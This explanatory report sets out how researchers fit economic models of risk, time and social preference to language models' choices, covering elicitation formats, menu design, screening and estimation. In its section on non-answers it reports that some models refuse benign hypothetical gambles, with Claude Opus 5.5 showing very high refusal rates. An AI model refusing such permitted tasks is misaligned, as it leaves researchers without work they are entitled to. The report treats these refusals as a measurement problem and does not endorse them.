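# Estimating behavioural parameters from language-model choices

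## What a behavioural parameter is and how choices reveal it

A behavioural parameter is a number in an economic model of choice that measures how strongly a chooser responds to some feature of the options. A coefficient of risk aversion measures how much expected gain someone will give up to avoid uncertainty, and a discount rate measures how fast a payment loses value as it is delayed. Loss aversion is the extra weight someone gives a loss compared with an equal gain. Inequity aversion is the dislike of ending up with more or less than another person. Economists have estimated these numbers for people for decades, largely from answers to simple questions about money. Since 2023, researchers have put the same kinds of question to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and fitted the same economic models to the answers.

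Parameters estimated from a language model's choices look just like those estimated from human choices, so they are easy to over-interpret. A discount rate fitted to a language model's answers may describe a stable tendency of that model, but it may also depend on the wording of the question, the sums offered, or the formula used to calculate the rate from the answers.

### From a choice to a number

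A utility function assigns a number to each option, and the chooser prefers the option with the higher number. For an amount of money x that arrives after a delay d, one common form is

U = x / (1 + kd)

where k is the discount rate. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, fitted this function to several language models. With k at zero, delay makes no difference; the larger k is, the faster a delayed payment loses value.

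Take a chooser who is indifferent between $800 now and $1,000 in 12 months. The two options must then have equal utility, so 800 = 1,000 / (1 + 12k). That gives 1 + 12k = 1.25, and k is about 0.021 per month. The $800 is the indifference point, the amount at which the chooser picks either option half the time. (For a gamble, economists call it the certainty equivalent.)

An experimenter observes choices, not indifference itself, and each choice only sets a bound on k. If a person takes $820 now over $1,000 in a year, k must be above 0.0183; if the same person turns down $780 now and waits, k must be below 0.0235. More questions narrow the interval. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, used this method with gambles, narrowing the intervals until they satisfied every choice and reporting the midpoints. In the example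 above, the midpoint is 0.0209. *Time Devours Things*, a study of pathological gamblers, instead derived a k from each option a person selected and took the mean. Each of those values depends only on the sums and delays in the question, so a different list of questions can produce a different mean even if the person's preferences have not changed.

A single indifference point always yields some k, whether or not the formula is right, so testing the formula requires a second point. If the first point gives a k of 0.021, $1,000 in 24 months should be worth about $667 now. If the chooser is instead indifferent at $700, that second point implies a k of 0.018, and no single k fits both points exactly.

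The estimated discount rate also depends on the formula used, so two researchers could report different rates from the same answer without either making a mistake. *The delay-reward heuristic*, a psychological study of such questions, gives exponential discounting as the main alternative. In this formula, value falls by the same proportion in every period. The first indifference point above then implies a rate of 0.0186 per month, and $1,000 in 24 months should be worth $640.

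Real choosers may also answer the same question differently on different days. Economists therefore add a choice rule, a formula that turns differences in utility into probabilities of choosing each option. The utility function and the choice rule together make a structural model, so called because its fitted coefficients have an economic meaning. If the model holds, a discount rate predicts answers to new questions, whereas a tally of how often people waited describes only the questions they saw. Bellemare (2023) points out in *Estimation of Structural Models Using Experimental Data* that experiments suit this kind of estimation because the researcher controls the choice environment and can vary one part of it at a time.

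Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, use "behavioral parameters" only for the mechanisms that turn preferences into choices, and estimate the preferences separately. This report follows a wider usage that also includes preferences, such as a weight on inequality.

### What a language model supplies in place of a person

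The model receives a prompt, which is text that sets out the options and the answer format. One prompt from Ross and colleagues offered $1,000 in one month, labelled A, or $920 now, labelled B. A chooser with a k of 0.021 values the delayed $1,000 at about $980 and so waits. A chooser would take the $920 only if its k were above 0.087.

A language model produces its reply one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. For each possible next token it computes a raw score, the logit. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, describe for economists how these scores become an answer. The probability of token i is

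P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where uᵢ is its logit, the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Suppose the logit of "A" exceeds that of "B" by 1 and no other token has any real chance. At temperature 1 the model answers A about 73 per cent of the time. At 0.5 the share rises to 88 per cent, at 2 it falls to 62, and as the temperature approaches zero the model answers A every time. If the two logits are equal, the split is even at any temperature. So for one-token answers the temperature leaves the indifference point where it is and changes only how sharply the answers swing on either side of it.

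Economists can't observe the strength of a person's preference, so they infer it from choices. With an open-weight model, whose internal computations anyone can inspect, Buchanan and Foster measure strength of preference directly from a single run, as the difference between the two logits (the logit gap). Companies that sell proprietary models usually hide the logits, so researchers ask the same question many times and count the choices. If a model takes $780 now in 30 of 100 runs, $800 in 50 and $820 in 72, its indifference point is $800.

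Jia and colleagues put their questions to each model 300 times and treated each query as a separate human subject. This can mislead, because people differ in their tastes, while repeated runs of one model on one prompt differ only through random draws from the same probabilities. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of those probabilities but adds no information about how the model would answer a differently worded question.

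The stakes also differ, because people in laboratory experiments often keep the money while a model receives nothing. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up assumes a model would do what it says it would do.

### The procedure

Most studies follow roughly the same sequence, and the time-discounting experiment by Ross and colleagues illustrates all of it.

1. Choose a task and a utility function. They took a task that psychologists had designed for people, a choice between some amount now and $1,000 later, and paired it with the formula above.
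2. Write the menus. A menu is one set of options put to the model in one prompt. Theirs combined immediate sums between $0 and $1,000 with delays from one month to 50 years, in 217 settings.
3. Collect repeated answers. They sampled each model 100 times per setting at temperature 1, or 21,700 answers per model. They also screened out models whose answers made no sense as discounting, for instance because the model preferred $0 now to a positive sum later. Six of the nine models failed.
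4. Fit the function. For each delay they located the sum at which the model switched, using a 50 per cent threshold, and then used nonlinear regression to find the k whose curve ran closest to those points.
5. Check the fit. They reported R-squared, the share of variation in the fitted points that the curve accounts for.
6. Vary the prompt. They changed the answer format, and also the order and labels of the options. A change of this kind, which leaves the economic content alone, is a prompt variant, and a parameter that moves under it is partly a fact about the wording.
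7. Publish the materials. They printed their prompts and listed the exact version of every model, such as gpt-4-0613, since a product name like "GPT 4" can cover several versions with different behaviour.

Studies differ most in how much they do at the sixth step, which also bears most directly on whether an estimate describes the model or the prompt.

### Two reasons to estimate

Researchers fit these parameters for two different purposes, and the same result can be a success for one and a failure for the other.

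The first purpose is to describe the language model itself. Buchanan and Foster's practical reason is that people increasingly let models negotiate, advise on savings and settle other trade-offs for them, but no one can spell out in advance what they would want in every case. When the instructions don't cover a case, the model's default attitude to risk determines the choice. On this view human data are at most a benchmark. If a model discounts the future far more steeply than people do, that is a finding its users would want to know.

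The second purpose is to use the model as a stand-in for people. The most influential proposal came from Horton (2023), who argued in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* that a program trained on vast amounts of human writing, and built to respond as a human might, is an implicit model of humans. He called it *homo silicus*. Economists could try an experiment on it in minutes and then run the promising versions on real subjects. Horton wanted "an indirect way to study humans" and said explicitly that he was not concerned with experiments on language models for their own sake. A model that discounts far more steeply than people do is a poor instrument for studying people.

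One of Horton's experiments shows how the two readings differ. He gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a set of choices that the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin had earlier put to people. In one, the chooser receives 400 either way and decides whether another person gets 400 or 750. Among the human subjects, 31 per cent chose the equal split. Without further instruction, the most capable version of GPT-3 chose the larger total across these games, but when told that it cared only about fairness, it chose the equal outcomes. A researcher describing the model would use the uninstructed choices, since the instructed ones mainly show that the model follows instructions. Someone simulating people would find the instructions useful, because a suitable mixture of instructed agents could reproduce the 31 per cent.

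Memorisation is a concern for both, because famous experiments are in the training text and a model might repeat their published results. Horton checked by asking GPT-3 what fraction of subjects had chosen the first option in four of the Charness and Rabin games. It answered 59, 57, 43 and 16 per cent; the true figures were 31, 78, 100 and 52. So it could not recite those results, though it may still have learned the general lesson of such papers. Ross and colleagues reworded the original prompts to reduce the risk of memorisation but could not rule it out.

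### The first estimates

Work on the first purpose began slightly before Horton's proposal. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) gave the model standard psychological tasks, including choices between gambles, and found that its behaviour depended strongly on how the tasks were presented. Horton's paper followed in January 2023, with experiments that cost about $50. Neither paper was mainly about fitting utility functions.

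Later in 2023, in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo divide 100 points between two goods at varying prices, 25 times per round for 100 rounds, in each of four domains. They gave the same tasks to 347 Americans. The pairs of goods were two risky assets; money today and money in a month; money for oneself and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. They then estimated two parameters per domain. The first is the weight on the first good (for the risky assets, the weight on the better outcome), where 0.5 means equal weight. The second is a curvature, where 1 means buying only the better bargain and lower values mean spreading the points more evenly.

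| Domain | Weight, people | Weight, GPT | Curvature, people | Curvature, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.618 | 0.508 | 0.335 | 0.488 |
| Time | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.981 | 0.466 |
| Self and other | 0.735 | 0.512 | 0.330 | 0.520 |
| Food | 0.583 | 0.501 | 0.386 | 0.491 |

Chen and colleagues read these estimates as preferences that make GPT a little more patient than people, more generous to strangers and less fond of meat. But the GPT estimates could instead describe how the model handles a price list, and be poor measures of its risk attitude, patience or generosity. All four weights are within about 0.01 of one half, and all four curvatures are also close to one half. Those values mean that when one good costs twice as much as the other, the model buys about a quarter as many units of it. The model seems to have applied this rule whether the good was a risky asset or a tomato, whereas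 people's parameters differ a good deal from domain to domain, as one would expect of tastes. When the researchers stated the prices the other way round, or offered 11 fixed bundles instead of letting the model divide its spending freely, its choices became so inconsistent that they declined to estimate preferences.

In 2024, researchers extended this work to more models. In June, Jia and colleagues estimated attitudes to risk and loss for three commercial systems. In August, Ross and colleagues studied three families of parameters in nine models, using the screening tests described above. Only GPT 4 and GPT 4 Turbo passed the tests for all three families.

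## How the choices are elicited

To elicit a choice, a researcher asks a model to pick from a menu with fixed payoffs. Knowing the payoffs lets the researcher interpret the answer in economic terms. For example, if a model takes $920 now over $1,000 in a month, the researcher can calculate a lower bound on its discount rate. The researcher couldn't calculate this from the model's description of itself as patient with money.

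*Alignment Revisited* (2025) defines a stated preference as a principle that a model gives in reply to a general prompt, and a revealed preference as the pattern in its decisions when it faces concrete scenarios. By this definition, choices between hypothetical gambles reveal preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) sets a stricter standard. In its experiment, 20 models chose between tasks, such as shorter and longer versions of the same job, and then had to do the ones they picked. By this standard, the money experiments described so far elicit only stated preferences, because no money changes hands. Adding a payment rule to the prompt doesn't make the preferences revealed, and it may not change the answers much either. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that hypothetical incentives had no substantial effect on how consistent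 four models' choices were.

How often a model chooses an option can also differ from the probability it writes down for that option. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B where a traveller leaving Indianapolis would fly, with 300 airports to pick from. When asked for one destination in 300 separate calls at temperature 1, the model chose Chicago O'Hare 97 per cent of the time and Chicago Midway the rest. When asked for a probability for every airport, it spread its answer over 34 destinations and put less than half the total on its top five. A choice rule predicts how often a model picks each option, so it should be fitted to the choice frequencies rather than the written probabilities.

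The results can also depend on whether a model is asked to make a choice or recommend one. Ross and colleagues had GPT 4 either play a person of a given age or advise one, and its attitude to losses shifted differently in the two roles. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered nine models a gamble with an expected value of 10 tokens, an invented currency. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had a certainty equivalent of 9.60 tokens when choosing for itself and 7.76 when choosing for a human, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had one of 9.50 in both cases. The prompt asked the models to estimate what the human would want, so Kimi's lower figure may reflect its guess about how cautious people are. For some models, then, the parameter is undefined unless the prompt says whose money is at stake. Assigning a model a persona can also change its answers. Wang and colleagues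 found significant changes in 36 per cent of their comparisons across several behavioural games, and they advise against using a persona unless the research question requires it.

### What each format records

Ross and colleagues presented each gamble in one prompt with a list of seven sure amounts. The model accepts or rejects each amount, so a single reply brackets the certainty equivalent. In their printed example, the gamble is a 10 per cent chance of losing $50 and a 90 per cent chance of losing $100, and the sure losses range from $50 to $100.

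The bracket can be wide, though. The last two sure losses on that list are $82.29 and $100. A risk-neutral model values the gamble at its expected loss of $95, so it accepts the first and rejects the second, and a researcher who takes the midpoint records $91.15. This looks like the mild risk-seeking over losses that people show, but it comes entirely from the spacing of the list. The prompt also states the expected value of the gamble, which gives the model the risk-neutral answer.

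A model that sees every amount at once can also make its answers consistent. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this by having models choose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. They showed the eleven sure amounts either together or each in its own context. Early OpenAI models were closer to risk neutral when they saw the amounts together, and the researchers conjecture that the list makes it easier to compute the gamble's expected value and compare it with the sure amounts. Among 2026 models, Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent differed by about 1.5 tokens between the two presentations, while those of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 did not differ.

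A two-option forced choice yields less information per prompt but keeps the comparisons separate. Buchanan and Foster limit the reply to one token, A or B, and measure the difference between the two logits. This format has no answer for indifference, so a model with no preference must still print a letter and may choose it by its label (position bias). *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a looser version for a set of moral dilemmas, which adds the answers "Equal" and "Depends". The researchers left those replies out of the preference rankings and reported their frequency separately. In an economic task, the "Equal" answers would be worth keeping because they mark the indifference point directly.

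In a free allocation, the model divides a budget, such as the 100 points that Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each answer shows the exact trade-off the model makes at a given price, whereas a binary choice shows only which option it prefers. But the model may simply follow a fixed rule, as GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to have done.

Wang and colleagues repeated that experiment with four newer models and then replaced the free allocation with 21 fixed options, 5 points apart. They scored the answers on the critical cost efficiency index, which is 1 when some utility function could have produced all 25 choices and falls as the choices contradict one another. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 stayed close to 1 in both formats. In the risk task, fixed options lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.953 to 0.853 and that of Qwen2.5 7B from 0.980 to 0.902. (A high score is weak evidence of a considered preference,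 because a model that always puts 50 points on each good also scores 1.)

In a second set of tasks, which included dividing money with a stranger and contributing to a public good, switching to fixed options changed the answers significantly in 11 of 20 combinations of model and task. Some of those changes may be trivial. For example, GPT-4o's minimum acceptable offer in the ultimatum game was $1 in all 100 runs, but the fixed options went up in steps of $5 and didn't include $1. The researchers still recommend open-ended answers wherever the task allows them. This advice suits comparison with human experiments but conflicts with the one-token format, which needs a short list of labels.

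When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the logit gap at the answer no longer measures a default preference. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the reasoning has often settled the choice by then. Buchanan and Foster tested the effect of written reasoning on four small open-weight models. The estimated coefficient of risk aversion fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.0114 to 0.0065 for Ministral 3 8B. It rose from 0.0079 to 0.0097 for Gemma 2 9B and from 0.0031 to 0.0039 for Qwen 3 8B. The scale parameter rose in all four, so differences in utility affected the answers more strongly.

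A reason the model writes after its answer cannot have influenced that answer. Ross and colleagues ask for the answer first in their prompt about waiting, so they record an immediate choice, but they ask for a calculation first in their prompt for the responder in the ultimatum game. Researchers may be unable to elicit an immediate choice from newer systems. Mikaelson and colleagues could not switch reasoning off for several of the frontier models they tested.

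### Menus, draws and wordings

The size of such an experiment depends on M, the number of different menus, and N, the number of repeated draws per menu. Ross and colleagues used 217 menus in the waiting game and 56 in the gambling game, with 100 draws per menu in both, at temperature 1. With open-weight models N can be 1, so Buchanan and Foster could use all their queries on different menus.

Drawing more responses to the same menus is no substitute for adding new menus. Suppose a model is offered the gamble above, an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, against sure amounts in whole tokens. It gambles every time against 9 tokens and takes the sure amount every time at 10. Fifty draws per amount place its certainty equivalent between 9 and 10, and 5,000 draws would give the same interval. Adding one menu with a sure amount of 9.5 would halve it.

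Mikaelson and colleagues found that most frontier models switch in a single step. In their token experiments, models that behave as risk-neutral get a certainty equivalent of 9.50, with an interval from 9.02 to 9.98, which is half a token below the expected value of 10 because of the menu. Repeated draws help more when a model switches gradually, because the share of each answer then shows how far the menu is from indifference.

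Taking more draws on one wording is no substitute for using several wordings. Suppose that the certainty equivalent estimated from one wording has a sampling error of 0.3 tokens, and that the certainty equivalent varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 0.4 tokens. As an estimate of the model's average across wordings, it has an error of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 tokens. Taking four times as many draws on the same wording reduces this error to 0.43, while spreading the original number of draws over four wordings reduces it to 0.36.

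Those figures are invented, but the ones for Claude Opus 5 are of the same order of magnitude. Mikaelson and colleagues estimated that its certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens under repeated sampling. Rewording the prompt without changing the information shifted the certainty equivalent by as much as 0.86 tokens, even after they excluded the most variable fifth of the results.

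### Competence tests and the models they remove

Ross and colleagues screened models with a different test for each game. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A model had to state both players' payoffs correctly, and six of the nine models passed. For the gambles, a model's answers within one list had to be consistent, with a single switch from rejecting to accepting. Only GPT 4 and GPT 4 Turbo passed. Both of these tests required more than 80 per cent of responses to be valid. In the waiting game, a model had to value a payment less the later it came and prefer some money to none at any delay. GPT 4, GPT 4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro passed.

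There is good reason to test whether a model understands the questions, because nonlinear regression returns a discount rate for almost any set of answers, including those of a model that doesn't. Claude 2.1 preferred $0 today to a positive sum later, so a discount rate (k) fitted to its answers may be meaningless.

The tests may select models on the same parameter whose estimate they are meant to protect. A very impatient model, with a k of 0.5 per month, values $1,000 in 50 years at 1,000/301, or about $3.32. That is only slightly better than $0 now, so a model that chooses with some randomness will often take the $0 and fail. The waiting test therefore probably removes extremely impatient models along with confused ones. Four of the six failures were of this kind (GPT 3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and the two larger Llama 2 models). Ross and colleagues concluded that language models discount more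 steeply than people, and if some of those four were merely impatient, the remaining models understate the gap. But the four may instead have picked whatever option contained the word "now", in which case they had no discount rate to measure, and a pass-or-fail result can't distinguish between these explanations.

The gambling test filters out models whose choices are noisy, even if their average preferences are stable. The first two sure losses in the printed example are $50 and $52.60, and a model that is nearly indifferent between them and the gamble will sometimes contradict itself. The remaining models are the decisive ones, and both are versions of one company's product, which is a narrow base for any statement about language models in general.

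Studies can handle a weak subject without excluding it entirely. Buchanan and Foster ran their consistency checks on all twelve of their models, published the scores, and estimated risk aversion for every one. Abels and colleagues include occasional random choices in the model they fit, so a noisy subject stays in the sample and a separate parameter measures its noise. Mikaelson and colleagues drop individual results and mark each gap in their charts. The largest shift in their token experiments, 4.12 tokens for Qwen3-8B, is among the results they dropped, because that model's choices did not change steadily with the sure amount. Unlike a list of only the models that passed, these approaches let a reader see what the exclusions did.

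Wang and colleagues recommend borrowing from human laboratory experiments by including worked examples and comprehension questions in the prompt, especially for complex tasks. But Ross and colleagues found that a single example of a risk-averse answer changed GPT 4's choices, while telling it to be risk averse had no reliable effect. An example meant to explain the task may therefore also introduce a preference.

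### Choosing the menus

Ross and colleagues took their menus from studies of people. Buchanan and Foster designed theirs to estimate the coefficient of risk aversion, β, and the scale parameter, κ, as precisely as possible. Each option is a portfolio with an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ. The utility of a portfolio is μ − βR, where R = μ² + σ², so the logit gap between two portfolios should be κ(Δμ − βΔR), where Δ denotes the difference between them.

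Combining 17 returns (2 to 18 per cent) with 10 standard deviations (10 to 55 per cent) gives 170 portfolios and 14,365 possible pairs. Removing pairs with no usable difference leaves 13,596. The number removed, 769, equals the 765 pairs with the same return plus the four with the same R.

Dominated pairs, in which one portfolio has both a higher return and a lower risk, were also removed for estimation. Every risk-averse chooser picks the same side of such a pair, so the choice gives almost no information about how risk averse the chooser is. In sampled data, the information in one draw is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking option A. This product is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0099 when p is 0.99, about 25 times less.

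From the remaining pairs they selected a D-optimal set, a standard tool of experimental design. An example with three menus shows the idea.

| Menu | Δμ | ΔR | Logit gap if κ = 0.5, β = 0.005 | Logit gap if κ = 1, β = 0.0075 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 200 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Q | 4 | 400 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| S | 8 | 200 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

A researcher can't distinguish the two parameter pairs using only menus P and Q, however often they are repeated, because Q is P doubled. Adding S makes the distinction possible. D-optimality scores a set of menus by the determinant of a matrix that sums the squares and products of the differences Δμ and ΔR. For two menus, the determinant is (Δμ₁ΔR₂ − Δμ₂ΔR₁)², so a high score requires large differences that are not proportional across the menus. With ΔR in hundreds, P and Q score 0, P and S score 144, and Q and S score 576, so a researcher limited to two of these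 menus would choose Q and S.

Scoring every possible set of several hundred menus is infeasible, so Buchanan and Foster used a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the menu that raises the determinant most. They chose 680 menus for the open-weight models and 400 for the proprietary ones, each with its mirrored menu, and drew 20 answers per presentation from the proprietary models. They gave every model in a group the same menus. Tailoring the set to each model would have been more efficient but would have made the models harder to compare.

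A D-optimal set favours extreme pairs, so the estimates might have been specific to it. Buchanan and Foster therefore re-estimated the seven open-weight models on randomly drawn menus. β changed by no more than about 12 per cent in any model, but κ rose in all seven, by 7 to 47 per cent. The estimated degree of risk aversion thus depended little on the menus, whereas the scale parameter partly reflected the menus used.

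### Separate sessions or one conversation

A researcher with 25 questions can start a fresh session for each, ask them one at a time in one conversation, or put them all in a single prompt. Buchanan and Foster used fresh sessions so that no answer could affect another. Wang and colleagues compared the other two arrangements, which they call multi-turn and single-turn, on the budget tasks described above.

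Using a single prompt made little difference for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but it substantially lowered the consistency of the two small models. When the task was to divide points with another person, the consistency index fell from 0.968 to 0.756 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.994 to 0.889 for Qwen2.5 7B. In the risk task, Qwen's index fell from 0.980 to 0.739. An analyst who saw only the single-prompt data would conclude that these small models have no coherent preferences.

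Wang and colleagues recommend the multi-turn form, partly because people in a laboratory also answer one question after another. This is sensible for a study that uses the model as a stand-in for people. It provides weaker evidence about the model itself, because the earlier answers stay in the context and the model can be consistent by repeating them. As a result, 25 answers from one conversation are closer to one observation than to 25. In fresh sessions the model has no earlier answers to copy, so agreement across menus is stronger evidence of a stable tendency.

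### Answers that are not choices

Some replies contain no usable choice. The model may refuse, ignore the required format, or break the rules of the task, for instance with an allocation that doesn't add up to 100. Researchers usually discard such replies and keep asking until the sample is full. Wang and colleagues reviewed twelve published studies and found that only four reported how many replies they had discarded. They recommend that every study report this number.

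The number of refusals matters because discarding them assumes that they would have split the same way as the other replies. Suppose that 100 draws on one menu give 40 choices of the sure amount, 40 of the gamble and 20 refusals. Discarding the refusals makes the model appear exactly indifferent. But the share for the sure amount could be anywhere from 40 per cent, if every refusal would otherwise have been a choice of the gamble, to 60 per cent, if every one would have been a choice of the sure amount. Readers can work out this range only if the study reports the number of refusals as well as the number of valid answers.

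Researchers also repair some replies. Huang and colleagues converted misnamed airports to standard codes where they could and discarded the others. In *Mind the Gap*, a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, sorted the replies into categories, which adds that model's mistakes to the data.

One-token designs have the same problem, but it is less visible. Buchanan and Foster measure the total probability that a model assigns to the permitted labels and call it completeness. It was above 0.999 for several models but only 0.758 for Llama 3.1 70B, which put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than A and B. The logit gap between A and B does not reflect the probability on those other tokens.

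Newer and larger models also refuse to answer. Mikaelson and colleagues describe Claude Opus 5.5 as extremely risk averse and report very high rates of refusal for it. But a model that declines to answer has not chosen the sure amount. Counting refusals as caution raises the estimate of risk aversion, while dropping them means the estimate rests only on the menus the model answered.

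## From repeated choices to an estimate

The choice rule linking utilities to answers is entirely a hypothesis when the subject is a person. For a language model, the step from logits to tokens is exact, because the software that picks each token applies it, but the link between utilities and logits is still an assumption.

### The choice rule

In a random utility model, the chooser adds a random amount to the utility of each option and takes the option with the larger total. The version that the economist Daniel McFadden set out in 1972 draws these amounts from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail. Buchanan and Foster prove that a language model's sampling step is equivalent to this version. Give each token i the total

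Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ

where uᵢ is its logit, τ is the temperature and εᵢ is a separate Gumbel draw. The probability that token i has the largest total is then the softmax probability, meaning the one given by the formula that turns logits into answers.

The proof is short for two options. Write g for (u_A − u_B)/τ. Option A wins if ε_B is below g + ε_A, and a Gumbel draw falls below any value z with probability exp(−e^(−z)). Averaging that probability over all values of ε_A, with the substitution t = e^(−ε_A), gives

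P(A) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t(1 + e^(−g))) dt = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

which is the softmax formula for two tokens. The software doesn't have to draw any Gumbel numbers for this to hold, since the two procedures produce the same probabilities.

In a study of people, the noise stands for everything the economist can't observe, such as moods and lapses of attention. A language model's logits are fixed once the prompt is fixed, so the noise comes only from the sampler. The equivalence requires the sampler to draw from the full distribution. Many services offer a setting called top-p that can discard unlikely tokens, and Buchanan and Foster set it to keep every token.

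### Where the assumptions enter

The proof holds for any logits at all, including those of a model that simply likes the letter A. It therefore can't show that a model has preferences. To read a logit gap as a difference in utility, Buchanan and Foster assume that

uᵢ = κVᵢ + ζ

where Vᵢ is the utility of option i, κ is the scale parameter, and ζ is a term common to every token in the prompt, which cancels when one logit is subtracted from another. This contains two assumptions. The scale κ must be the same in every prompt, and one utility function, with the same coefficients, must apply throughout. If κ were larger for some kinds of menu than for others, the fit could mistake part of that difference for a difference in taste.

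In their portfolio task V is μ − βR, where β is risk aversion and R is σ² + μ². Take a portfolio with a 5 per cent return and a 10 per cent standard deviation, against one with 12 and 20 per cent. Their values of R are 125 and 544. With β at 0.004, the riskier portfolio is ahead by

7 − 0.004 × 419 = 5.3

units of utility. With κ at 0.4 the logit gap is 2.13, and at temperature 1 the model picks the riskier portfolio about 89 per cent of the time.

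The majority choice flips when β reaches 7/419, or about 0.017, more than four times the assumed value. Changing κ never flips it. At a κ of 0.04, the model would still choose the riskier portfolio 55 per cent of the time.

### Least squares on logit gaps

For open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster first combine the logit gap on each menu with the one on its mirrored menu, which cancels any constant preference for a label. They then regress the corrected gap on the differences in return and in R:

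gap = θ₁Δμ + θ₂ΔR

Under the assumptions above θ₁ equals κ and θ₂ equals −κβ, so β = −θ₂/θ₁.

In the menu above, Δμ is 7, ΔR is 419 and the gap is 2.13. Suppose the model also compares a portfolio with a 10 per cent return and 30 per cent risk with one that has a 12 per cent return and 45 per cent risk. Then Δμ is 2 and ΔR is 1,169. If the measured gap is −1.07, in favour of the safer portfolio, solving the equations for the two menus gives θ₁ = 0.400 and θ₂ = −0.0016, so β is 0.0040. With hundreds of menus, no pair of slopes fits every gap, and least squares gives the pair with the smallest sum of squared errors.

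Because β is a ratio of slopes, it doesn't depend on how large the logits are. Doubling every logit doubles both slopes and leaves β where it was. This is convenient, since the size of a model's logits has no economic meaning, but it complicates the standard error. The usual solution is the delta method, which approximates the ratio by a straight line near the estimate:

Var(β) ≈ [Var(θ₂) + 2β Cov(θ₁, θ₂) + β² Var(θ₁)] / θ₁²

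Suppose the standard errors are 0.01 for θ₁ and 0.00008 for θ₂. If the two estimates are uncorrelated, β has a standard error of 0.00022. If their correlation is −0.8, the standard error of β falls to 0.00013 because the errors in the two slopes partly cancel in the ratio. The approximation fails when θ₁ is close to zero, where a small error in the denominator can change the ratio greatly.

When β is estimated from logits, a small standard error means that the menus closely determine the best-fitting β. It does not measure how much the answers would vary on a second run, because running the same prompts through the same model again would give the same logits. The regression has residuals because the utility function only approximates whatever produces the logits. The standard error can be small even if the quadratic formula is wrong.

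### Maximum likelihood on sampled choices

When a company hides the logits, the researcher has only counts. On menu j the model gives nⱼ valid answers, of which Yⱼ are A. The choice rule says that each answer is A with probability

pⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(γ₁Δμⱼ + γ₂ΔRⱼ)))

where γ₁ = κ/τ and γ₂ = −κβ/τ. The log-likelihood measures how probable a pair of slopes makes the counts:

L = Σⱼ [Yⱼ ln pⱼ + (nⱼ − Yⱼ) ln(1 − pⱼ)]

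A computer searches for the slopes that maximize L, and β is again minus the second slope divided by the first. Buchanan and Foster's version also includes an intercept for the average tendency to choose the first label.

Suppose a model picks the riskier portfolio in the first menu in 18 of 20 draws. With κ at 0.4, a β of 0.004 gives a log-likelihood of −6.5 and a β of 0.010 gives −7.9, so the lower β makes the counts about four times as probable. But a κ of 0.8 with a β of 0.010 fits the counts just as well as a κ of 0.4 with a β of 0.004. As with the proportional menus discussed earlier, only a menu with a different balance of return and risk can distinguish the two pairs.

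The same method works for choices with more than two possible answers. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had open-weight models play the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a pot to offer another. They treated each tenth of the pot as an option, gave each option a utility that falls with inequality, and applied the softmax rule to all the options. For standard errors they used the bootstrap, which re-estimates the parameters on many random resamples of the answers and measures the spread of the estimates. This avoids the delta method's straight-line approximation, but the resamples can't include answers that never appeared in the original data.

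### Temperature, scale and other noise

Sampled choices identify only the ratio κ/τ. A model with a κ of 0.4 at temperature 1 has the same choice probabilities as a model with a κ of 0.8 at temperature 2. A researcher who sets the temperature can recover κ by multiplying γ₁ by τ. If companies fix the temperature and don't disclose it, an apparent difference in κ between their models may only reflect different temperature settings. The estimate of β is unaffected because it is a ratio from which τ cancels. Buchanan and Foster suggest that anyone who can set the temperature check this by repeating the estimation at several fixed values. β should stay the same, and γ₁ should be proportional to 1/τ.

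*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) suggests that the sampler is sometimes a minor source of noise. Helzner estimated a sensitivity parameter, which plays the role of κ/τ, for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one task, the models chose which of several insurance claims to investigate, 300 times at each of five temperatures. GPT-4o's sensitivity fell by about 25 for each unit increase in temperature (90 per cent interval 7 to 52). Claude's estimated sensitivity was 71, 53, 73, 71 and 55 at temperatures of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

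If the sampler were the only source of noise, sensitivity at temperature 0.2 would be four times that at 0.8. At temperature zero, where the sampler adds no randomness, it would have no upper limit. Claude's estimates look nothing like this. The test is imperfect because the models first wrote an assessment of each claim, and the temperature affected that text too. Still, the finite estimate at temperature zero must reflect choices that the utility function fails to explain, which a logit model counts as noise. A low scale parameter estimated from sampled choices may therefore mean either that the model chooses inconsistently or that the researcher has the wrong utility function.

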